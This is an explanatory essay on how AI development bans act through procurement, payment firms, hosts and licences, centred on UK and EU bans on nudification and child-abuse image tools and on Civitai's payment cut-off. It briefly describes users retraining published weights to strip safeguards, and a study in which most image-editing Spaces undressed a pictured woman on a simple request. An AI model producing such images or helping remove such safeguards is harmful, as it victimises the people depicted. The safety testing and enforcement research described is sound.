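# How bans on AI development work through procurement, insurance and licensing

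## How a ban can bind people who are never prosecuted

A ban on AI development is a legal rule that forbids making, supplying or using a certain kind of AI system or component, with criminal or regulatory penalties. Existing bans cover tools that make sexual images of real people, exports of advanced chips to China and some uses of face recognition. US proposals would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Only some of these are bans, such as an Illinois law against AI therapy chatbots. A Tennessee bill would make it a felony to train a language model to give its users emotional support.

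Prosecutors and regulators seldom punish anyone under many of these rules, because the violators are numerous, anonymous, abroad or hard to detect. A ban can still influence a developer through an indirect channel, which means that it changes what other people are willing to do for the developer. For example, a hospital may decline to buy the product, or an insurer may decline to cover it. Many of the people who make these decisions work for intermediaries, which are firms the developer depends on, such as chip makers, cloud providers, app stores and payment companies.

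### Why prosecution often fails

A prosecutor needs a defendant whom a court can identify and reach. Curl and Rozenshtein list situations where prosecutors lack one: foreign adversaries, anonymous users, autonomous AI systems, and harms so diffuse that no single defendant is responsible. Someone who misuses AI can automate anonymous accounts, route traffic through foreign servers or hide behind encryption, which makes tracing them expensive and sometimes impossible.

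Easy copying adds to the difficulty, as it did for copyright holders a generation earlier. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts that large-scale infringers once needed a business model because mass copying took heavy investment. On a network, many people could match that volume by each sharing a few copies with friends and strangers for free. Congress responded in 1997 with the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who shared works without seeking a profit. But enforcement did not receive matching funding or priority, and infringement did not return to its earlier level. A trained AI model is also a set of files, and once a developer has published them, anyone can copy them and run the model on a private machine.

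How easily officials can detect a violation depends on the rule. They can check whether a developer submitted a model for review or whether a declared chip shipment crossed a border, but smuggled chips are harder to detect. To learn whether a company's internal practices match its public promises, they depend on whistleblowers, audits or investigations. The agency in charge may also lack the authority, expertise or budget to enforce the rule. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than no rule, since it burdens the firms that comply while bad actors ignore it.

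### What a violator weighs

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes to that person, exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the value the person puts on an amount of money, then

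EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

The offender keeps the income Y minus the punishment f with probability p, and otherwise keeps all of Y. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the formula simplifies to Y − pf. The product pf is the expected penalty, and the offence is profitable on average whenever the gain from it exceeds pf.

An invented example shows how this works for AI. A developer can gain $2m by selling a banned tool. The chance of a fine is 1% and the fine is $10m, so the expected penalty is $0.1m. The developer comes out $1.9m ahead on average and the ban fails. Now suppose that the developer also sells lawful products, under contracts that will bring $8m in profit, and that there is a 30% chance of losing those contracts if the developer sells the banned tool. That adds $2.4m, for a total expected cost of $2.5m. The ban now succeeds, although the fine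 is no higher and prosecutors are no busier. (The $8m has to be profit. If it were revenue with a profit margin of 25%, the expected loss would be $0.6m and the ban would still fail.)

Fines alone could hardly have the same effect. If the chance of punishment were 1%, a fine would have to exceed $200m to outweigh a gain of $2m, and few small developers could pay it. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". *Foundations For Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) counts this inability to pay among the main reasons why holding only the wrongdoers liable does not prevent harm on online platforms.

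A developer with the same banned tool and no other business has no contracts to lose, so the threat from customers leaves its expected cost at $0.1m. Losing a supplier can still hurt it. If payment companies refuse to process its sales and its gain drops from $2m to $50,000, the expected penalty of $0.1m is enough to deter it. Buyers of lawful products can therefore raise the cost of a violation only for firms that have such buyers, while intermediaries can reduce the gain for anyone who needs them.

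Becker's model can already account for the lost contracts. Besides probability and punishment, Becker listed other influences on the number of offences, including the income a person can earn legally. The higher that income is, the weaker the incentive to offend.

In the simplified formula, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine, but Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that probability matters more. He knew of no prominent theory that explained it. The survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour* reports that most studies find that the probability of punishment deters crime, and that its severity has a weaker effect. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that governments may get more from better detection of AI violations than from higher penalties. The studies in the survey cover crime in states, police districts and campuses,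 so their findings may not apply to software companies. If they do, a customer who is likely to notice a violation and cancel should deter more than a remote chance of a very large fine.

### How a ban reaches third parties

The most obvious reason for a third party to act is its own legal risk. A statute may forbid financing or hosting a banned system as well as making it, or a court may hold a firm liable for knowingly helping. The risk depends on the details of the liability rule, and some rules backfire. Zittrain describes two early online defamation cases. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe because it considered the company a passive distributor. In 1995 another court held a rival service, Prodigy, to a publisher's stricter standard because it had tried to screen out objectionable posts. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress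 overrode that decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields US platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2023 the US Supreme Court also found that Twitter, Facebook and other companies had not aided and abetted terrorist attacks through the algorithms that matched content to users. Legal risk therefore often puts little pressure on American platforms.

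Contracts can extend a ban's effects. Many business contracts contain a compliance-with-law warranty, a promise that the supplier and the product comply with all applicable law. A developer who sells a banned tool may break that promise even if never prosecuted, and the customer may then have the right to cancel or claim damages. Depending on the wording, a ban in a country where neither party does business may not count as "applicable". Buyers can also add a flow-down clause, a term that suppliers must impose on their own suppliers, so that a ban affects several tiers of firms. Regulators sometimes require such arrangements. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes firms that must include a right to inspect third parties in their contracts and must pressure or punish the violators they find. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for agencies short of resources, but warns that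 bad design would give firms large and unaccountable power.

A developer of a banned system may also be unable to collect the price in court. Under section 134 of the German Civil Code, in a translation published by Edward Elgar, an act that violates a statutory prohibition is void unless the statute leads to a different conclusion. In the United States, a court that learns that a contract is illegal must decline to hear a suit to enforce it, according to RVCC's *Chapter 9*, part of a college law textbook.

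English law gives judges more discretion. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016). Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The bets never took place, Mirza kept the money, and the court let Patel recover it. Mondaq's *Patel v Mirza (2016)* sets out the majority's test. Judges ask what the prohibition is for and whether refusing the claim would serve that purpose, whether refusal would affect other public policies, and whether it would be a proportionate response to the illegality. Three justices objected that such an open-ended list would make outcomes uncertain. Under this test, a customer who paid in advance for a banned AI system might get the money back, so a seller could not count on keeping it.

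The doctrine has less force than it seems to. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (2025) concludes that the American rule does little to stop people from using unlawful terms, because courts refuse to enforce such terms but the law has no general penalty for writing them. The same reasoning applies to whole contracts for banned tools. A company that sells a face-recognition system on a three-year contract with annual payments might need a court to enforce payment, but a website that takes $10 by card before it produces an image never does.

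A bank or university may drop a developer to protect its reputation, even when no law requires it to, because its customers or staff would object. A ban gives the objectors an easy argument, since they can call the product illegal instead of merely distasteful. Such decisions can lead to over-compliance, in which a firm also refuses lawful activity to stay well clear of the ban.

### Gatekeepers

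Legal scholars have a theory of when the state should make third parties responsible in this way. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who could stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Kraakman had in mind lawyers and accountants, whose clients often cannot complete a fraud without their help.

Kraakman proposed four conditions for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain later applied to the internet. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must be unable to deter it. Private incentives to stop it must be absent or too weak. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or where else they could go. And legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the harm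 to innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper.

A gatekeeper can act as a bouncer, a chaperone or a whistleblower. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, as a payment company does when it closes the account of a listed website. A chaperone can watch and influence what a client does over a long relationship. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. The bouncer's work is the cheapest and the easiest to do at scale, but it depends on a test that requires little knowledge of the customer.

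Scholars disagree most about the second condition. Spier and Van Loo reject the long-held assumptions of American courts and legislators that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors and that liability would choke innovation. A platform can earn money from bad actors and has little financial reason to protect people outside its network, such as many victims of fake sexual images. Spier and Van Loo accept that liability can chill useful activity, but they would address that through the standard of fault and the level of damages rather than by granting immunity. Their argument does not rule out the risk that platforms will refuse too much. Zittrain cites work by the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argued that strict liability, which applies without any fault, would make online gatekeepers do so.

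The third condition fails when wrongdoers stop needing the gatekeeper. Grokster, a company whose software let users swap files directly, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Zittrain observes that the defeat had no practical effect on how such software was distributed and used, because the newest file-sharing networks had no central service to shut down. People who run a downloaded AI model on their own computers are in much the same position because they don't need a central service either.

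### Three senses of "licence"

A government licence permits something that the law otherwise forbids, such as exporting a controlled chip. If officials refuse the licence, the ban applies in full. A professional licence is the permission a person needs to practise an occupation. A state board can withdraw a therapist's or doctor's licence without a criminal trial, and because their income depends on it, the possibility of losing it is a serious threat even where fines are small.

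A model licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its model or software. It can forbid uses that no law forbids, and it can repeat a legal ban so that violating the ban also breaches the licence. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Once a customer has downloaded the model, the developer usually has to sue to enforce them.

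### The AI supply chain

An AI product depends on a sequence of firms. Curl and Rozenshtein divide it into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, the companies that build applications on the models, enabling platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and end users. One company can operate at several stages. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and offers them to the public.

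The first stages are the most concentrated. Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use to print them. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the cloud infrastructure that most AI developers use, and they can revoke a customer's access immediately.

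A banned customer needs only one willing supplier, so a ban is more likely to hold at a stage with few suppliers. Suppose that each supplier has a 90% chance of refusing the customer, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 90% with one supplier, about 73% (0.9³) with three, and about 12% with 20. Real suppliers do not decide independently. Those under the same law tend to refuse together, while a supplier in another country may face no ban at all.

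This kind of power is also crude. A chip maker cannot tell whether a buyer will use its chips for medical research or surveillance, so a restriction at that stage affects both. Firms near the end of the supply chain know more about how people use a product and can refuse more precisely, but they are easier to replace. Curl and Rozenshtein note that where a market is easy to enter, rules that bind only the established firms may shift activity to less scrupulous ones. This is displacement, in which a banned activity moves to another supplier, host or country instead of ending.

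### What would show that a ban caused a change

A company that withdraws a product after a ban may have done so for unrelated reasons. Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but also the weakest. A withdrawal in the week a law takes effect suggests that the law caused it, but firms often act earlier, when a bill looks likely to pass, and the scandal that led to the law may also have scared them into withdrawing the product.

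The reasons people give for stopping work can help show whether a ban caused the decision, though their reliability depends on who is speaking and to whom. A company may blame a ban when it closes a product that was losing money, or may claim to have acted on principle when a ban forced it to stop. A contract term that cites the statute, an insurer's written exclusion or testimony in court is better evidence than a press release.

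A comparison with places that lack the ban provides even stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 of 100 banned tools disappear from one country in the year after its ban, while 30 of 100 similar tools disappear from a neighbour without one. The ban then accounts for roughly ten of the 40, and some cause common to both countries accounts for the rest. But if that cause is a payment company that changed its policy worldwide because of the first country's ban, the comparison understates the ban's effect. This is a serious problem with global intermediaries, and the only remedy may be to find out why the company changed its policy.

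Closed tools may also reopen elsewhere. If eight of those ten tools reopen with a foreign host, the ban has ended two. It may still have reduced use of the other eight, since a tool that has lost its payment company and its place in search results may come back with far fewer users. Counts of users or sales therefore measure a ban's effect better than counts of websites, though they are much harder to get for anonymous services.

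## British and EU bans on making sexual-image tools

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to build certain AI tools, even if nobody has used them. Section 72 covers tools for making sexual images of children, and section 99 covers tools for making fake intimate images of real people. Many of the latter are called nudification tools because they remove the clothes from people in ordinary photos. The EU has banned both kinds of tool since 2 December 2026 through additions to its AI Act, which are quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

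British law previously punished people who used such tools but left the tools themselves legal. Making, possessing or sharing sexual images of children was already a crime, including images made with AI. According to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026), Parliament also criminalised sharing intimate deepfakes in 2023 and creating them in 2025. The Home Office's *child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes how offenders take an off-the-shelf image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks such material, found an anonymous webpage with links to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

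A ban on tools lets police go after one maker instead of thousands of users. But makers can be as anonymous as users, so much of the Act's effect depends on web hosts and mainstream developers, who are easy to find and have lawful businesses to lose.

### What is in force

The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 99 was one of them. Section 72 starts on a day that the Secretary of State sets by regulations, and in late August 2026 the official text still marked it as "prospective", with no start date. Unless ministers have brought it into force since then, prosecutors can charge someone for making abuse images but cannot use section 72 against the person who built the model. The Scottish and Northern Irish versions of the offence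 also had no start date. The Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide when those begin.

| | UK, section 72 | UK, section 99 | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Generators of sexual images of children | Generators of fake intimate images | Both |
| Start date | None by late August 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | Placing on the market, putting into service, using |
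| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison, a fine or both | Three years in prison, a fine or both | €35m or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Role of safeguards | No specific defence | Defence for a maker who proves "all reasonable steps" | Provider needs "adequate technical safeguards" |

### What counts as making a tool

Section 99 makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images, or to supply or offer to supply one. The word "adapt" matters because few offenders could afford to train an image model from scratch, but they can download a published model and train it a little more.

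The definition of "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". This covers an app, a website that runs a model on its own servers, and a file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A tool counts even if it only facilitates the creation of images, so a small add-on file that makes a general model better at producing nudity could count. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone paid for the tool or made an image with it.

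Section 72 also covers possession. A person who receives a tool without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another defence protects people who possess or supply a tool without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it is. Section 99 has no possession offence, so someone who merely keeps a nudification app on a laptop does not commit an offence under that section.

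Under section 99, the court must decide whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the developer made or supplied the tool for use as a generator of intimate images. This test addresses developers who claim that their tool was meant for something else. If a website calls itself a fashion app and tells customers to upload only photos of themselves, but its advertisements show undressed celebrities, a jury could convict despite the disclaimer. The test also helps makers of general image models, since most people would not see a program that draws landscapes and logos as a nudification tool merely because someone has misused it.

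Consent is relevant only to the defence, not to the offence itself. To use the defence, the developer must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images of others without their consent. A company that makes fake nudes only of consenting adult performers would therefore still need the defence, and would presumably have to check who its customers are and whose pictures they upload.

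Section 72 has no reasonable-person test and no defence for taking reasonable steps. A mainstream developer would have to rely on the wording of the offence, which requires that someone made or adapted the thing "for use for" creating abuse images. The Home Office says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose. The factsheet does not bind courts, but the wording of the offence supports the same reading.

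#### Directors and companies

If a company commits either offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is guilty too. Connivance means roughly that they knew and let it happen. Under section 250 of the Act, as Tang explains, a company is also criminally liable when a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. If a senior manager at an image-editing company launched an "undress" feature, the manager, the company and a director who approved it could all face charges.

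Personal liability matters because a director can still be imprisoned if a small company escapes a fine by going bankrupt. The director may also have to comply with the notification rules for sex offenders, which apply to both offences if the sentence is at least 12 months in prison. For someone who hopes to work in the software industry again, that may be worse than the fine.

#### Conduct abroad

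The offences also apply to UK nationals and to companies formed under UK law when they act abroad, so a British company cannot avoid section 99 by moving its developers to another country. This rule does not cover a foreign company that builds a tool abroad. Prosecutors might argue that such a company supplies the tool in England whenever someone there opens its website, but they would still have to identify its owners and bring them to court.

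### What "all reasonable steps" means for a mainstream developer

If the developer of a general image model loses on the reasonable-person test, it has to prove the defence, and prosecutors do not have to show that its safeguards were poor. The word "all" also sets a high standard, because the defence could fail if the developer omitted a single measure that the court considers reasonable.

The Act does not list the measures. The Home Office published guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, but it is written for the police and has no statutory force. A more practical starting point for developers is a safety protocol from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the child safety organisation Thorn. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes measures that make it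 harder to prompt or adapt a model to produce such images. For companies that host models, it suggests monitoring, access controls and a process for responding to misuse. The protocol is voluntary and concerns images of children, so it does not define what section 99 requires. A court could still ask why a company had ignored similar precautions for images of adults.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests to undress the person in an uploaded photo, scan finished images for nudity, close the accounts of people who keep trying, and fix weaknesses that users report. If its competitors use an inexpensive filter that blocks most undressing requests, the company would struggle to explain why it did not. It would also need dated records of its tests and decisions, because it may have to prove years later what it did.

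A company that publishes its model weights has fewer options because it has to take precautions before release, such as removing nude images from the training data. Users may be able to undo these precautions by training the model on nude images of their own. AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse and is particularly concerned about models that people run on their own machines. Neither the Act nor any known court ruling settles whether, if a company knows that users can easily remove its safeguards, keeping the weights private is one of the reasonable steps it should have taken.

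Section 99 is likely to make mainstream developers more careful before it closes many dedicated sites, because a large developer would lose almost no income by blocking nudification, while the operator of a dedicated site would lose the whole business.

### How a notice puts pressure on hosts

The Act conditionally exempts internet service providers, a term it uses more broadly than usual to mean anyone who provides access to the internet or a service on it. A company that only transmits data does not commit the offence, so a broadband provider has no duty under these provisions to block nudification sites. A company that stores users' files, such as a web host or a library of AI models, is exempt if it did not know that a file was a banned tool when the user uploaded it and promptly removes or disables the tool once it knows.

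Suppose that an anonymous user uploads a nudification model to a public model library. The library is exempt from liability while its staff don't know about the model. If a charity then emails them a link and a description, and they look at the model, the library keeps its exemption only if they remove it promptly. Otherwise, prosecutors can try to show that the library is supplying the tool. They would still have to prove the rest of the offence, but the library, unlike the anonymous uploader, would be a defendant they could identify and locate, and it would have money.

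Emailing a host about a tool costs far less than investigating an anonymous uploader, and anyone can do it. The email also saves the host, a "bouncer" in Kraakman's terms, from having to find the tool itself. But the uploader can move to a host outside the UK that ignores such emails, or pass the file directly to other users.

The exemption also gives hosts little reason to search for banned tools, because they can't lose the exemption over tools they don't know about, and a host that never looks will seldom know. But unlike the 1995 ruling against Prodigy, the exemption does not penalize hosts for searching. They keep their protection as long as they promptly remove what they find.

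Some hosts will probably remove lawful models, because they lose very little by deleting one and risk prosecution if they keep an unlawful one. A complaint does not prove that a model is a banned tool, and the reasonable-person test can be hard to apply to a model that draws nude figures for artists. The Act also sets no time limit for acting "promptly". Section 100 gives platforms 48 hours after a report to take down intimate images, and cautious hosts might apply the same limit to tools.

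Section 77 creates a more serious offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for people who run services for child abusers, but it also had no start date in late August. Prosecutors would have to prove intent to facilitate child sexual abuse. The host exemption does not mention payment companies, which do not store the tools and so have nothing to remove.

### Permission to test

The ban on abuse images made it legally risky to test directly whether a model can produce them, because a successful test creates an illegal image. PublicTechnology reported that developers could be criminally liable even if they were testing for safety. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed. AISI adds that most companies had to rely on indirect and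 imperfect methods.

Sections 111 and 112 of the Act let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. An authorisation is a form of government licence, because the regulations can attach conditions to it, impose fees to recover the government's costs, and allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw it. They can also make it an offence, punishable with a fine, for testers to break the conditions.

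Ministers could have exempted all safety testing, but then anyone caught with abuse images might claim to be a tester. The memorandum also cites the sensitivity of the material and the risk that a tester ignores the safety conditions. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. PublicTechnology describes plans for an expert group to help prevent leaks and support researchers, who may find the work distressing.

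The bill originally covered only tests for child abuse material. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened the power in November 2025, so that it would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Without a licence, a developer can still test whether its model undresses adults by using photos of volunteers, because the offence of making such images applies only where the adult has not consented. The developer does need a licence to test for child abuse images, because consent does not make them lawful.

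The list of offences includes section 72 but omits section 99. The omission could matter to a researcher who retrains a published model to see how easily it becomes a nudification tool, because that might count as adapting one. The researcher would have to rely on section 99's separate defence for acts that serve to prevent or investigate crime, or argue that no reasonable person would think the model was for use as a nudification tool. Ministers can add section 99 to the list by regulations.

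The power to make these regulations has existed since 29 June 2026, but it does not itself authorise anyone. Parliament must approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State must then choose the testers. Until then, a developer that wants to know whether its model can produce child abuse images has the same legal problem as before.

### The EU ban

The EU rule forbids anyone to place a banned system on the market, put it into service or use it. The rule covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, unless that person has explicitly consented to that particular use of AI. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. British law deals with users through separate offences of creating, requesting and sharing intimate images.

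A general image model can stay on the EU market if it has adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. "Adequate" seems to demand less than the British "all reasonable steps", although regulators and courts could narrow the difference. A developer that sells in both markets may find it simplest to build one set of safeguards that meets the stricter British wording. Abuse detection is of little use once people run the model on their own computers, so companies that publish their models' weights face much the same uncertainty in the EU as in Britain.

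The penalties differ more. The EU can fine a company up to €35m or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above a turnover of €500m, so a company with a turnover of €10bn could be fined up to €700m. This is a serious threat to a large developer that does business in Europe, but an anonymous website may have no assets that a regulator can find. The EU ban also does not carry the prison sentences that British directors could face.

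### Prosecutions and changes so far

There is no evidence yet of a prosecution under section 99. In early December 2026, the offence was about five months old and the police had had the Home Office's guidance for less than two months. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), published on 2 December, lists the ban on nudification tools among the government's actions against online abuse but mentions no prosecutions.

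Police already have trouble enforcing the older offences. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, difficulty getting platforms' data and national borders can hinder prosecutions over sexual deepfakes, including in investigations of images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. On 7 October 2026 the campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a formal complaint about how police investigate image-based abuse. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* draws on testimony from more than 100 survivors and on data from forces across England and Wales. It concerns investigations of images, not tools, but the same forces have to enforce section 99, and tracing a foreign developer is unlikely to be easier than tracing a person who shared a picture.

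There is also no documented case yet of a developer adding safeguards, or a host removing a tool, because of the British Act. AISI encourages companies to adopt its protocol but does not name any that have. Any company that tightened its filters in the summer of 2026 might have done so because of the coming EU ban or the scandal over Grok.

The number of abuse images in circulation does not show whether the bans work. The IWF found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but almost all of that period came before section 99 took effect, and section 72 was not in force at all. The figure does show how fast the problem was growing, and it gives researchers a baseline for later comparisons.

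NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge the ban's effect.

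## Payment firms, web hosts and the market for nudification tools

Payment companies pressured the makers of sexual deepfakes more than a year before the British and EU bans on nudification tools began. In May 2025 the model-sharing website Civitai lost the company that processed its card payments and announced that it would delete every AI model of a real person. Thousands of those models soon reappeared on another site. Traffic to the leading websites selling nudification grew slightly over the same months.

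### What Civitai hosted

Civitai lets people share image models and use them to generate pictures, which they pay for in an on-site currency called Buzz. The technology news site 404 Media, which has investigated Civitai since 2023, reports in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of Civitai's backers. Most of the models are adapters, small files that teach a general image model a new style, character or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) analysed more than 230,000 models that users had published on Civitai by January 2025. About 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000 files, imitated a particular person. The share of the site's images that were "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

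Civitai's rules about depicting real people dealt mainly with what visitors could see on the site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes the resulting loophole, in which an adapter broke no rule as long as the sample pictures on its page were not explicit. Someone could publish an adapter of an actress with ordinary portraits, and a user could download it and run it at home with a pornographic image model. Users could also post "bounties", or requests for others to make something. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Civitai displayed a notice on some bounties for real people that allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use. People could still ignore these limits once they had the file.

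### The loss of card payments

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it also stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made such content harder to find. Civitai told users that regulators, legislators and the public were scrutinising AI content more closely. Its November 2025 post *From Regex to Real-Time* gives a narrower reason, that payment processors needed the new categories.

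Civitai's concessions did not satisfy its card processor. On 20 May, the company announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday. The processor withdrew a day early, on Thursday 22 May, without warning. Civitai blamed payment companies that treat AI platforms as high-risk, especially those that allow adult content, "even when it's legal and moderated". It had enough money to last for months, and it planned to accept cryptocurrency and US bank transfers. When users asked why it did not reverse the April rules, since they had failed, Civitai replied that specialist payment processors would not begin talks without those rules.

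Also on 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the removal, due to be completed that week, as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners. The rule covered both celebrities and private individuals, and applied even to images that were not sexual. It extended to fan art of Indiana Jones because Harrison Ford played the character. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the policy, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is more than would be expected from the January figures, perhaps because of later uploads or a broader definition.

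Civitai's announcement also cited two new laws. One was the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing sexual deepfakes without consent and makes platforms responsible for removing them. President Trump had signed it that week. The other was the EU's AI Act, which had rules on deepfakes but did not yet ban nudification tools. Neither law required Civitai to delete a model that generates clothed images of an actor. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted in July 2025 that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes.

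The payment companies therefore seem to have mattered more than the laws. Their demands set the deadline, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models and blamed payment processors. But the two causes may be connected, since a processor might drop a customer because it expects stricter laws. Civitai's notices don't name the processor or quote its reasons.

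Card payments returned after about five months, in October 2025, when the company launched Civitai Green, a service that took ordinary card payments through Stripe. The company credited its moderation system, which by then detected celebrities automatically, saying it showed payment partners how much control the company had over its content.

Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, had meanwhile added to the pressure through its model licence, which prohibited sexually explicit output from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site's own image generator would stop offering Stability's core models.

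### Where the deleted models went

Civitai's users started saving models before the deletions. They organised the work on the chat service Discord and shared software that copied models in batches to Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing AI models. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deletions, which included each file's hash, a string of characters that identifies the file. The new copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. The archivists ran a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get a link to the new copy.

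The 5,000 models that a reporter found are at most about a tenth of those deleted, but there may be more. People who did not know about the archive would have had more trouble finding a model than before. Without counts of users before and after the move, it is impossible to say how many deepfakes the deletions prevented.

In a larger study, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026, *Monet*) searched eight hosting sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting copies. Most were for sexual images or copyrighted characters, and only 935 imitated real people. A large batch from Civitai appeared on the archive CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after the new content rules. Yet the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Of the 8,318 such models on CivArchive, only 997 had disappeared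 from Civitai, which suggests that people backed up most of them in case of future bans.

CivArchive mainly links to files on other sites. About a quarter of the archived models had copies on Hugging Face. Only 424 accounts had uploaded these copies, so Hugging Face could have removed them all by closing those accounts.

#### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent but do not forbid models of real people. When Transformer asked about the models in July 2025, a spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others online. It did not ban the main uploaders, who still offered many similar models.

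A year later, Hugging Face faced criticism over Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven undressed her in response to a simple request. The study also used a language model to inspect the code of popular Spaces, and found that only 3% checked the finished images and none checked the requests or the uploaded pictures.

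To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but always returned an error message. The Spaces received 1,081 requests in a week, about 60% of them to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. The Spaces had no sexual branding, so a rule against tools that advertise nudification would not have covered them.

Hugging Face reportedly admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it was not technically possible to filter requests and results across the whole platform. In a letter of 30 July 2026 from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain the technical limits. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police reporting service Pharos and the French media regulator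 Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

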